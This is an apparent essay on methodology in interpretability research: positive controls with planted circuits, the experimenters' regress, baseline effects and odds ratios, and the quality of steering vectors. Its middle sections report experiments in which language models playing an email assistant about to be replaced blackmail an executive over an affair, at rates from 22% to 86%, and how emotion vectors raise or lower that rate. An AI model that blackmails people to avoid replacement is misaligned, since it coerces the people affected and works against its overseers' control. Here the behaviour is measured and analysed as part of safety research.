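Both planted circuits passed the tests, as they should. Four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did not pass them all. The one for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the other two, including the IOI circuit, passed none. Without the planted circuits, a reader might have suspected that the tests were too strict for any circuit to pass.

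The tests could still make the opposite error and pass a flawed circuit. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no departure from the ideal, so a test too weak to detect departures would pass every circuit. Some trained circuits failed, so the tests can detect some flaws, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

Compiled weights also differ from trained ones, so a method that works on Tracr models might fail on trained models. InterpBench, another benchmark from 2024, reduces this difference. Its developers trained networks to follow Tracr circuits and penalised any contribution from components outside the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the resulting weights and activations as close to those of naturally trained transformers. The paper also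 adds descriptions of what 163 components do, across 84 circuits, so that researchers can test explanations of a component's function as well as claims about its location.

Planting a circuit can fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the InterpBench procedure to 30 more programs. In 21 cases the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight usable models. A team that did not check the networks' behaviour might have blamed its interpretability method for missing a circuit that the network did not contain.

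Planted circuits have since revealed errors that other measures missed. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a known IOI circuit and scored methods on how well they ranked its true connections above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Edge activation patching, which patches each connection separately, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Yet edge activation patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small for finding circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour on the IOI task. Mueller and colleagues suggest the low score may be due to the smaller number of examples they gave this method, which is slow to run.

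A positive control is meant to catch a method's failure to detect something real. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 16 InterpBench circuits, missed connections made up between 72% and 81% of the errors of three methods, and false connections made up the rest.

A positive control can fail because the method for scoring circuits is unreliable, even when the search for them works. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing all the signals outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared planted circuits with copies of the same size in which they had swapped some connections. They checked which circuit better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. In one task, when they replaced the outside signals with zeros, the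 worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons. In those comparisons, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuit. When they used signals from other prompts instead, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons. This control would have shown a team using zeros that its score was unreliable on that model.

Success on a planted circuit does not show that the instrument works on mechanisms nobody designed. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own planted test, which assumed that only a few pairs of parts interact and that the right pairs were among the candidates. Natural mechanisms may violate both assumptions. Tracr also supplies labels for the parts, and nobody has such labels for an ordinary model.

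### Mechanisms that other methods have established

GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible two-digit year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones. This greater-than task is suitable for testing cross-layer transcoders because much of the computation happens in the MLPs, which the transcoders imitate.

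*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports such a test. Goodfire's researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. They traced the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten highest-scoring answers for the 1711 sentence. They then varied the starting year across about 100 versions of the sentence and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

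The transcoder recovered part of the mechanism. Many of the features connected the last digits of "1711" to the position where the model gives its answer, and the most influential ones favoured large numbers. The top feature for the answer "18" responded to later years in passages full of dates, including one year in Roman numerals. It raised the scores of years after about 12.

However, that feature had much the same effect whatever the starting year, and favoured "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire used only the 1711 sentence to choose features, and when the starting year is 11, a feature that always favours years after 12 looks like a comparison. Other features depended on the starting year but covered narrow ranges. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One influential feature did the reverse of the task, favouring small numbers after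 small starting years. Some features had no clear counterpart in the 2023 account, such as one that favoured even years after odd ones and also responded to phrases like "pros and cons".

Goodfire concludes that transcoders find relevant and interpretable features, and the results support that. But I wouldn't call them a full pass as a positive control.

 None of the features Goodfire describes tracks the starting year across the whole range, as the neurons do.

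Several choices could explain the gap. Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined many sentences to select neurons, and Goodfire suggests that doing the same might have produced a cleaner circuit. The method used to calculate each feature's contribution was designed for ordinary transformers and may not suit transcoders. Goodfire also picked the clearest features by hand, did not intervene on any of them, and set no threshold for recovery. The result still matters for the rhyme studies because, if a transcoder can break up a mechanism that exists, failing to find planned-word features with one is weak evidence that a model does not plan.

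An established mechanism is also less certain than a planted one. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, counts how many of the published components each agent recovers. It treats recovery as a sign that the agent's circuit is real, since people found those components without using the agents' reward. But the published circuits may contain parts that don't belong. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model, so an instrument that missed those connections might have been right to leave them out.

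### The original result on the original model

A team can also test its instrument on the model where the original team found the effect. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this by reproducing two established studies to demonstrate its software. Passing this test shows that the instrument can detect an effect of the kind and size in dispute. Tests on a planted circuit or a different mechanism can't guarantee that.

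Reproducing the original finding is the weakest positive control because its expected result is the least certain. If a fault produced the original finding and the new instrument shares that fault, both teams will get the same wrong result and the control will pass. If the control fails, either the instrument or the original claim could be wrong.

Jacopin could not run this control for lack of access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and instead asks which is the smallest model where the whole rhyme result replicates, including the features at the newline. Finding such a model would give later teams a public positive control.

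### What a null result is worth

How much a replication result tells us about a claimed mechanism depends on whether the instrument works. Suppose the mechanism has a 50% chance of being real, and a working instrument detects a real effect 90% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A broken instrument gives a positive result 5% of the time whether or not the effect is real.

If 4,000 such claims are tested, half of them true, and each test uses an instrument that is 95% likely to work, then 1,900 of the 2,000 true claims are tested with a working instrument, which misses 190 of them. The other 100 are tested with a broken instrument, which misses 95. The 2,000 false claims produce 1,900 null results. True claims therefore account for 285 of the 2,185 null results, so the probability that the mechanism exists after a null result is 0.13.

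If the instrument is only 5% likely to work, it misses 1,815 of the true claims. The probability that a claim is true after a null result is then 0.49, so the team has learned almost nothing from that result.

| Chance that the instrument works | Probability of the mechanism after a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The result of a positive control changes the estimated chance that the instrument works. Suppose a team initially gives the instrument a 50% chance of working, and the same detection rates apply to the known case. If the known effect shows up, that chance rises to 95%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 10%, and a null result on the disputed claim then leaves the probability of the mechanism at 48%. Without a control, a null result would have lowered it to 36%.

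Doubt about the instrument weakens a positive result less, since even in the worse case the result raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.65. But this assumes that a broken instrument rarely gives false positives. If it gave a positive result half the time regardless of the truth, like a milder version of the faulty CDC kit, the probability would rise to just 0.52, and only a negative control could reveal the fault.

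### When the control itself fails

A team can use its positive control as a gate, deciding in advance not to interpret the main result unless the control passes. If the control fails, a null main result is inconclusive, and the team still has to work out why. The instrument may be broken, the known case may have been a poor choice, or a working instrument may have missed the known effect by chance, which would happen one time in ten with the numbers above.

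*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a control that passed in one model and failed in another. The paper trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and labelled each feature with the next token most strongly associated with it. If a feature specifically helps the model predict that token, ablating it should harm predictions of that token more than other predictions. Ablation had this effect for 45% of the features tested. The other features might not have had that role, or the test might have missed it.

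For the positive control, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that would most raise a token's score, then ablated it. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the features, so low sensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. The remaining features could still matter, because when the researchers instead switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65% of the features across both models had the expected effect.

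In Pythia-410M, ablating the calculated directions often had the wrong effect, so the control could not validate the test. Yet 42% and 58% of the features passed the test at the two layers studied, compared with at most 2% of similarly active features that had other labels, so the test was evidently detecting something. The control may have been the problem, because adding a direction can raise a token's score even if the model was not using that direction. The features that passed therefore remain credible, but the failures are inconclusive.

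Researchers can also discover faults in a control only after running it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a concept could be read from a Gemma model's activations, but steering with it did not change the model's behaviour. The steering was applied at one layer and one token position, so the null result may apply only there. The study included a positive-control run, but the paper treats it as only diagnostic until it is repeated with corrected prompts and a direction computed from the training data alone.

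### The experimenters' regress

All of this assumes that researchers can tell a good instrument from a bad one without already knowing the answer. The sociologist Harry Collins questioned that assumption in *Changing Order* (1985), using a dispute over gravitational waves.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with aluminium bars, at about 1,000 times the rate that theory predicted. Six other experiments found nothing. Whether Weber or his critics had the better detector depended on whether the waves were arriving at that rate. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, in which scientists judge a result by the quality of the detector and the detector by whether its results are correct. He argued that scientists break this circle by negotiating within their community, and that no formal test of the apparatus can break it.

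The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can calibrate a detector on a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the disputed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which should reproduce hydrogen's known spectral lines before anyone trusts it on an unknown substance. Weber's critics injected acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected the pulses, but Weber's analysis method could not detect them, even when the critics used it. Franklin argues that this, along with errors in Weber's analysis, gave physicists good reasons to side with the critics.

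Collins answers that calibration might not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that the injected pulses resembled gravitational waves. Weber later argued that real pulses were longer than the critics expected, but the critics had looked for long pulses and found none. Weber had also suggested that a bar might amplify weak waves by releasing stored energy. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* recounts that Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by injecting pulses too weak to register. None became detectable over two months.

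Collins is right that calibration cannot force a determined critic to agree. But Franklin's argument about evidence is stronger, because other physicists could test each objection to the surrogate. Franklin also says, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics experiments.

It may be more typical of interpretability, where researchers often do not know what form a mechanism would take. A planted circuit corresponds to the injected pulse, and a critic can object that it does not resemble the natural one. For example, when edge activation patching fails on the planted IOI circuit, someone who trusts the method could dismiss the failure by saying that the trained model is unlike GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues' explanation, that they used too few examples, is easier to check by running the method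 again with more.

### When the known case is much easier

Franklin's reply is weakest when the surrogate is much easier to detect than the disputed effect. Suppose a control has made a team 95% sure that its instrument works, but the instrument would detect the disputed effect only 30% of the time. A null result then lowers the probability of the mechanism from 0.5 to 0.43, instead of 0.13. If the instrument would detect the effect only 10% of the time, a null result lowers the probability to 0.49, the same as with an instrument that almost certainly does not work. A positive result is still informative, since with 30% detection it raises the probability to 0.85. An easy control can show that an instrument is not completely broken, but it cannot make a null result on a harder case convincing.

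*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested whether a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had an effect specific to that concept in the model Qwen3-14B. To pass, the vector had to beat three sets of comparison vectors both on its average effect and on its effect near the bottom of the range, where steering helped least or did harm. It failed. The paper argues that such a failure can't be interpreted until researchers show that some vector can pass, so it used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French as a positive control. That vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

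This shows that the test can be passed, but changing language is probably a much cruder effect than reducing sycophancy. The control also used 512 test items, compared with 128 for the sycophancy vector, and a different version of one comparison set. A vector for making text less toxic, perhaps a closer match, passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen. Luo and colleagues had calibrated the part of the test that concerns the average effect, but they did not know how often the other part would miss a real effect. They reasonably describe the sycophancy result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

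Too small a sample can cause the same problem even when the control is well chosen. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study that used physiological measurements, found no effect in individual participants although its positive controls passed. It then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends reporting a sensitivity calculation, based on the variation in the measurements, alongside positive controls.

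Jacopin made such a calculation for the newline patch, but it assumes that the patch would transfer a plan if there were one. Only a positive control can test that assumption. Patching the last word of a line is an easy control, because the word itself sets the rhyme. A harder control is to patch the newline in Gemma-3-27B, where Ma and Rui changed the rhymes that way. If Jacopin's code also changed the rhymes there, it would show that the code can move a plan from a newline, though a critic could still object that Gemma 2 2B is a different model.

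## Matching the baseline before comparing effects

An instrument that passes its positive control can still give a misleadingly small effect if the second model behaved differently from the first before the intervention. The two models have to match in their baseline rate of the behaviour and in their competence at the task it depends on. A vector that promotes blackmail can barely raise the rate in a model that already blackmails 95% of the time. If a model can't rhyme, steering will not change its rhymes, whatever its activations contain.

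### Floors, ceilings and odds

A ceiling effect occurs when the baseline rate is so high that an intervention has little room to raise it. A floor effect occurs when the rate is so low that it has little room to fall. Near the floor, a real increase may also be too small to notice.

Odds make these cases easier to compare. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% rate has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If an intervention raises the rate to 60%, the odds become 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which is six times as high. An 86% rate has odds of about 6.1, and the same sixfold increase raises them to about 36.9, a rate of about 97%. The table applies the factor of six to three baselines, in both directions.

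| Baseline | Odds multiplied by 6 | Change in points | Odds divided by 6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | +4.7 | 0.2% | −0.8 |
| 20% | 60% | +40 | 4% | −16 |
| 86% | 97.4% | +11.4 | 50.6% | −35.4 |

A team that compared only percentage points would conclude that the intervention was much weaker at baselines of 1% and 86% than at 20%, although the odds ratio is six in all three rows. Comparing probability ratios doesn't solve the problem, because the intervention triples the 20% rate to 60%, and no intervention can triple 86%. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis*, a paper on medical statistics, notes that the odds ratio and the probability ratio are nearly equal when both rates are below about 10% but diverge at higher rates.

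The baseline also affects how many runs a team needs. With 100 runs per condition, a rise from 20 cases to 60 is unmistakable, but a rise from 1 to 6 could easily be due to chance. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, note that steering can change the probabilities of words related to a concept but leave those words too unlikely to appear in sampled text. The measured rate then looks constant even though the intervention is working.

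### Why an equal odds ratio is an assumption

An intervention may not multiply the odds by the same number at every baseline. Medical researchers face the same question when they apply a trial's result to patients at higher or lower risk. Some assume that a treatment multiplies every patient's risk by the same number, while others assume that it multiplies the odds by the same number. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, observe that both assumptions rest on "purely empirical considerations".

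Some theory supports using odds to compare steering effects. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that the log odds of the concept rise linearly with the amount of that direction present. Adding the direction with strength *m* then adds a fixed amount, *a* × *m*, to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the baseline. The probability follows an S-shaped curve as *m* changes, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

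They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about personas, such as whether the model agreed with statements typical of a psychopath. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, which also made the persona more likely. A formula that added the two influences in log odds predicted the model's average behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. With many examples in the prompt, the behaviour was near its ceiling at every steering strength.

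The rule broke down at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar S-shaped curve for a simplified model and mostly observed it in real models. At some strengths and layers, however, the steered models began producing strings of punctuation and no longer followed the curve.

Averaging across scenarios can also make equal odds ratios look like different effects, even when the average baselines match. Suppose two models each blackmail in half of their runs. The first does so half the time in every scenario, while the second does so 1% of the time in half the scenarios and 99% of the time in the rest. If steering multiplies the odds of blackmail by six in every scenario, the first model's average rises to 86% and the second's only to 53%. A replicating team therefore needs the rate for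 each scenario as well as the average.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for 171 emotion concepts. The researchers computed these vectors from the model's activations on short stories. In one set of tests, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

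Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a suite of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced especially extreme responses. From a 22% baseline, the rate could rise by up to 78 percentage points but fall by at most 22, so the experiment could detect a large increase more easily than a large decrease.

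The effect of the "anger" vector does not fit a constant odds ratio. At moderate strength it increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with. A replicating team that tested only the high strength might have recorded little blackmail and concluded that the vector had no effect.

The 22% figure comes from an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails anyone. A team that repeated the test on the released model would have a baseline near zero. If that baseline were 1%, the same sixfold increase in odds would raise the rate to only about 6%.

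### A replication that started at 86%

*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models (2026)* repeated the work on Google's Gemma 4 31B and had the opposite problem, because the model chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering. The project's model card, *Gemotions*, lists 100 runs for each of the four conditions. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a case study posted on the forum LessWrong, used a similar scenario on the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B, with only 15 to 20 runs per condition. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the published rates.

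| Model | Steering | Blackmail rate | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 86% | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | Calm added | 82% | −4 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Desperate added | 89% | +3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Calm subtracted | 91% | +5 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 67% | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | Towards calm | 13% | −54 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Towards desperate | 80% | +13 | 2.0 |

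The Gemma 4 team says that the high baseline limited the range of effects it could observe, and that a scenario with a lower baseline would probably show larger ones. This limit applies to "desperate", which could have added 14 points at most, but it doesn't explain the weak effect of "calm", which lowered the rate by only four points out of a possible 86. If "calm" had divided the odds by six, the rate would have fallen to about 51%. On Gemma 3, steering towards calm cut blackmail from 67% to 13%, so a high baseline does not prevent a large decrease.

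The Gemma 4 team also writes that the nine-point spread between 82% and 91% "demonstrates causal influence" of the vectors. With 100 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large between those two conditions about 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the statistical test, and the team picked the largest of several gaps. The results fall in the predicted order, with calm below the baseline and the other two conditions above it, but that would happen about one time in twelve even if steering did nothing. These results are weak evidence that the vectors affect blackmail in Gemma 4.

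The Gemma 4 results are better evidence against a large effect of "calm" under the settings the team used. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 6, which rules out the 35-point fall that a sixfold reduction in odds would cause. The experiment provides much less evidence about larger doses. The team injected each vector at one layer with a coefficient of 0.05, but the same coefficient can produce different doses in different models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models (2026)*, steering nine models at similar strengths changed the activation of "happy" by 16 in one version of Llama 3.2 3B and by 7,591 in one version of Gemma 3 1B. The paper attributes most of this variation to differences in how the models' activations are spread out, rather than to how strongly they represent emotions. The small changes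 in Gemma 4 could therefore come from a weak dose, a weak mechanism or both.

The team also compressed Gemma 4 to fit it on a consumer graphics card, storing each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. The team argues that this did not damage the emotion vectors, because the vectors for words such as "afraid" and "scared" still pointed in nearly the same direction. This similarity does not show whether compression changed the 86% baseline or the model's response to steering, and the team reports no blackmail rate for the uncompressed model. The results apply to the 4-bit version in that scenario and neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's finding about Claude.

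In the Gemma 3 study, equal amounts of steering in opposite directions divided the odds by more than ten and multiplied them by about two. A constant shift in log odds would not predict this difference, but both ratios are very imprecise because there were so few runs. The study also didn't compare the fall to 13% with the effect of a random vector of the same strength. Still, it shows that a team can get around a ceiling by steering in the other direction, without changing the prompt.

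### Whether the model can do the task

Two models can have the same rate of a behaviour for different reasons. A model that never blackmails may have understood the emails and declined to use them, or it may have failed to connect the affair with the executive who plans to replace it. Steering might change the behaviour in the first case, but in the second it can't supply an inference the model is unable to make.

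An intervention also cannot disrupt an ability the model lacks. If a model gets every problem wrong, as happened with an arithmetic task in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removing a head cannot lower its score.

Jacopin left Llama 3.2 1B out of the newline patching test, which uses poems in rhyming couplets, because the model rhymed in only 0% to 8% of its lines on these poems. Jacopin judged that a model would have to rhyme at least 15% of the time for a change of rhyme to be detectable. Gemma 2 2B met that threshold, rhyming in 20% to 42% of its lines.

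A threshold is needed because the test's ability to detect a patch's effect depends on how often the model rhymes. If a patch transfers a plan perfectly, the new rhyme should appear about as often as the model normally rhymes. For a model that rhymes 15% of the time, a patch that works in one out of ten rhyming lines would produce the new rhyme in 1.5% of lines, just above the 1.4% that Jacopin's test on Gemma could detect. For a model that rhymes 4% of the time, the same patch would produce the new rhyme in 0.4% of lines, too few for the test to detect. The patch would have to work in more than a third of that model's rhyming lines to be detected.

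Without patching, 28% of Gemma's lines kept the poem's own rhyme. Given that competence rate, a perfect transfer should have produced the other poem's rhyme in roughly 28% of lines, but the patch produced it in 0.9%.

Jacopin uses a 15% threshold to decide whether a model's patching result counts as evidence. Llama did not meet it, so its patching test is inconclusive. Counting that test as a second null result would have made the evidence against planning look stronger than it was. Jacopin registered decision criteria before the runs but does not say whether they included this threshold. The gap between the two models is wide enough that any threshold from 9% to 20% would have led to the same decision.

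Steering can also change a model's answers on a task the model can't do. For its positive control, *Representation Without Control* steered a model while it classified prompts by whether a gain or loss was "realized" or only on paper. Steering made the answer "realized" more common at every strength, as intended. But the model's accuracy stayed near chance, and its answers were strongly biased towards "paper". The vector may have changed which word the model preferred without affecting any judgement about gains and losses.

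Interventions can destroy competence too. In the Gemma 3 study, removing a direction associated with the decision to blackmail reduced blackmail from 67% to zero, but when the researcher read the outputs, all of them were gibberish. Steering towards "desperate" at double strength also reduced blackmail to zero, but only 7% of outputs were still coherent. At the lower strength, all the outputs steered towards calm were coherent, so a general breakdown did not cause the fall in blackmail to 13%. A replicating team should measure competence with and without the intervention.

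### Changing the prompt, the model or the scale

The most direct way to fix a mismatched baseline is to change the prompts. Jacopin's small models never rhymed on bare prompts, but they rhymed up to 78% of the time when given a few lines of verse to set the pattern. A team replicating the blackmail experiment on Gemma 4 could make the threat of replacement less urgent until the baseline fell from 86% to about 22%.

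The objection is that this changes the experiment. A less urgent threat may make the model's activations less "desperate", so the team would be adjusting the state it meant to steer. Other prompts can also be unsuitable for the test. The poems that Jacopin used for Llama in other experiments keep one rhyme throughout, so their third line does not introduce a new rhyme for a patch to transfer. Even on those poems, Llama used the poem's rhyme in only 61 of 540 unsteered lines (11%), below the 15% threshold.

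In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, adding examples to the prompt changed the baseline a lot, while the effect of steering stayed roughly constant in log odds. If that held for blackmail, a team could change the baseline without changing the effect it wanted to measure. But a yes-or-no question about a persona is much simpler than a scenario in which a model reads emails and decides what to do, so the result would need to be tested there.

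Another objection is that tuning lets researchers try settings until they get the result they want. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated another part of Anthropic's emotion study on Gemma 2 27B but did not tune any choice inherited from the original to make the two models agree, so agreement counts as evidence. In one exploratory test, none of 12 scenarios activated the expected emotion vector most strongly, partly because some vectors had high readings on every scenario. After Hollowell corrected for this and used a looser criterion, all 12 passed. Hollowell calls this a clue and not a finding, because the correction came after the original test had failed.

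Tuning a prompt on unsteered runs is less of a problem than tuning it on steered ones, since the team can't see whether a change helps its hypothesis, but it can still introduce a bias. Suppose a team wants a prompt with a 20% baseline and tries 50 prompts ten times each, and the true rate for every prompt is 40%. By luck, about eight of them will produce blackmail in two runs or fewer. If the team picks one of those and compares its original ten runs with new steered runs, the rate will seem to double even if steering does nothing. The team should settle on a prompt first and then measure the baseline again with new runs.

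Choosing another model avoids rewriting the prompt but introduces other differences. Hollowell notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B come from different model families and developers, and that one of them has no assistant training, so the study cannot show which of these factors caused a difference in the results. Excluding a model, as Jacopin did with Llama, leaves the test unchanged but narrows the conclusion, in that case to a single model.

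When only the baseline rate differs, the first remedy should be to report results on several scales, since this leaves the experiment unchanged. A team can give the rates with and without steering, the change in percentage points and the odds ratio, with an interval for each. It can also test several steering strengths in both directions to see whether the effect flattens near a ceiling. If the behaviour depends on a single word, the team can read that word's probability directly, which detects changes near the floor that sampling would miss.

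If a model cannot do the task with the original prompt, no choice of scale will make the effects comparable. The team then has to change the prompt or the model, and it should publish the results from the original prompt alongside the new ones. If the effect appears only with the new prompt, the team has shown that the mechanism can operate under those conditions, but it still has not tested the mechanism on that model with the original prompt.

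## Checking the quality of an extracted vector or feature

Matching the baseline does not help if the steering vector is poor. The teams that steered Claude and Gemma towards calm each computed a "calm" vector from their own model's activations. If one of those vectors pointed only roughly towards calm, steering at the same nominal strength would have had a weaker effect, and the team would have underestimated how much calm affects that model.

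### Computing a vector from two averages

Most teams extract steering vectors by difference in means, which subtracts one average from another, as in the "Mary" and "John" example. To get a vector for "calm", a team runs the model on texts that express calm (A) and similar texts that do not (B). The team records the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over many tokens, and computes v = mean(A) − mean(B).

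A vector for calm can be computed by averaging a model's activations over calm texts and subtracting the average over a comparison set. Averaging reduces random variation between texts, and subtracting removes what the two sets share. The vector then contains everything that differs between the sets on average, which may include more than calm. If the calm texts are also shorter, part of the vector represents length, and adding more texts of the same kind will not remove it.

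*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a reason to prefer the difference in means. In an idealised case where every pair of texts differs by exactly the same vector, the difference in means recovers that vector. A common alternative, taking the direction in which the differences vary most, fails in this case because the differences do not vary.

Anthropic's emotion study used a version of this method for 171 emotions. For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onwards, then subtracted the average over all emotions. This largely cancelled out differences in topic, because every emotion had the same topics. The researchers also removed the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues, since those directions probably had little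 to do with emotion. When Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, this last step removed 18% of the variance in the vectors.

### How sampling noise weakens a vector

Suppose the true difference between the two sets has length *m*. Activations have *d* coordinates, each coordinate varies between texts with standard deviation *s*, and each set has *n* texts. Both averages contribute a variance of s²/n to each coordinate of the vector, so the squared length of the noise is about 2s²d/n. With thousands of coordinates, the noise is almost perpendicular to the true direction, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the whole vector. The expected cosine between the vector and the true direction is therefore about

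m / √(m² + 2s²d/n)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular.

Nobody knows the true direction in practice, but a team can compute the vector twice from separate texts and compare the results. The two estimates share the signal but have independent noise, so their expected cosine with each other is the square of the value above. The table uses m = 8, s = 1 and d = 4,096.

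| Texts per set | Length of the noise | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two estimates | Behaviour rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 128 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 512 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 59% |

The last column estimates the effect on a steering experiment. Teams usually scale a vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the steering strength. At a strength of 10, the vector from 32 texts adds only 4.5 units along the true direction, and the vector from 512 texts adds 8.9. The estimates are based on the assumptions that a perfect vector would raise the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 60%, multiplying its odds by six, and that the shift in log odds is proportional to the number of units added along the true direction. The increase in the rate is less than half as large with 32 texts per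 set as with 512, although both teams would report the same strength.

A team that skips the scaling adds the right amount of the true direction on average, because noise does not systematically lengthen or shorten the vector along that direction. But with 32 texts, the team also adds a noise component twice as long as the signal, which could disrupt the model's output.

The formula assumes equal, independent noise in every coordinate, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so it's safer to measure how stable a vector is. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. In most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs, and a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above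 0.95. These cosines slightly overstate the accuracy of the vectors from smaller samples, because Braun drew those samples from the same 500 pairs. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.95 with the 500-pair vector would mean about 0.93 with the true direction. Even so, these vectors needed far fewer examples than the ones in the table.

### Five checks and their blind spots

| Check | What the team does | What can go unnoticed |
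|---|---|---|
| Held-out separation | Tests whether the vector distinguishes texts that the team did not use to compute it | A weak dose, or a difference such as length that runs through all the texts |
| Agreement | Computes the vector twice from separate texts | A bias that both sets of texts share |
| Specificity | Compares the vector with those for similar concepts | A vector that is distinctive but does not affect behaviour |
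| Reconstruction error | Checks that the features add up to the activations they should reproduce | Wrong labels, or a concept in the part that is missing |
| Separate steering test | Steers on a task where the vector's effect is easy to recognise | A vector that fails only on the disputed task |

The usual measure of held-out separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen calm text scores higher along the vector than a randomly chosen text from the other set. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example above, the vector from 32 texts per set has an AUC of 0.99 on new texts but delivers less than half the intended dose. The two sets are eight standard deviations apart along the true direction, so even a vector that captures less than half of that distance separates them well.

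The vector has to be tested on new texts. Even if the two sets did not differ systematically, a vector computed from 32 texts in each would separate those same texts by about 16 standard deviations because it fits their noise, and it would be useless for separating any others.

Agreement between two estimates is a better test for noise. But two halves of one dataset can share a confound, so a team should also compare vectors from texts with different authors or formats. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used difference in means to build two versions of a vector meant to make models' written reasoning reflect what influenced their answers. The cosine between the two versions was 0.80 on Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 on Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 on Qwen-3.5 9B. A vector can still be useful when agreement is low, though. The paper's optimised vectors were almost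 perpendicular to both of the others on all three models, but changed behaviour about as much.

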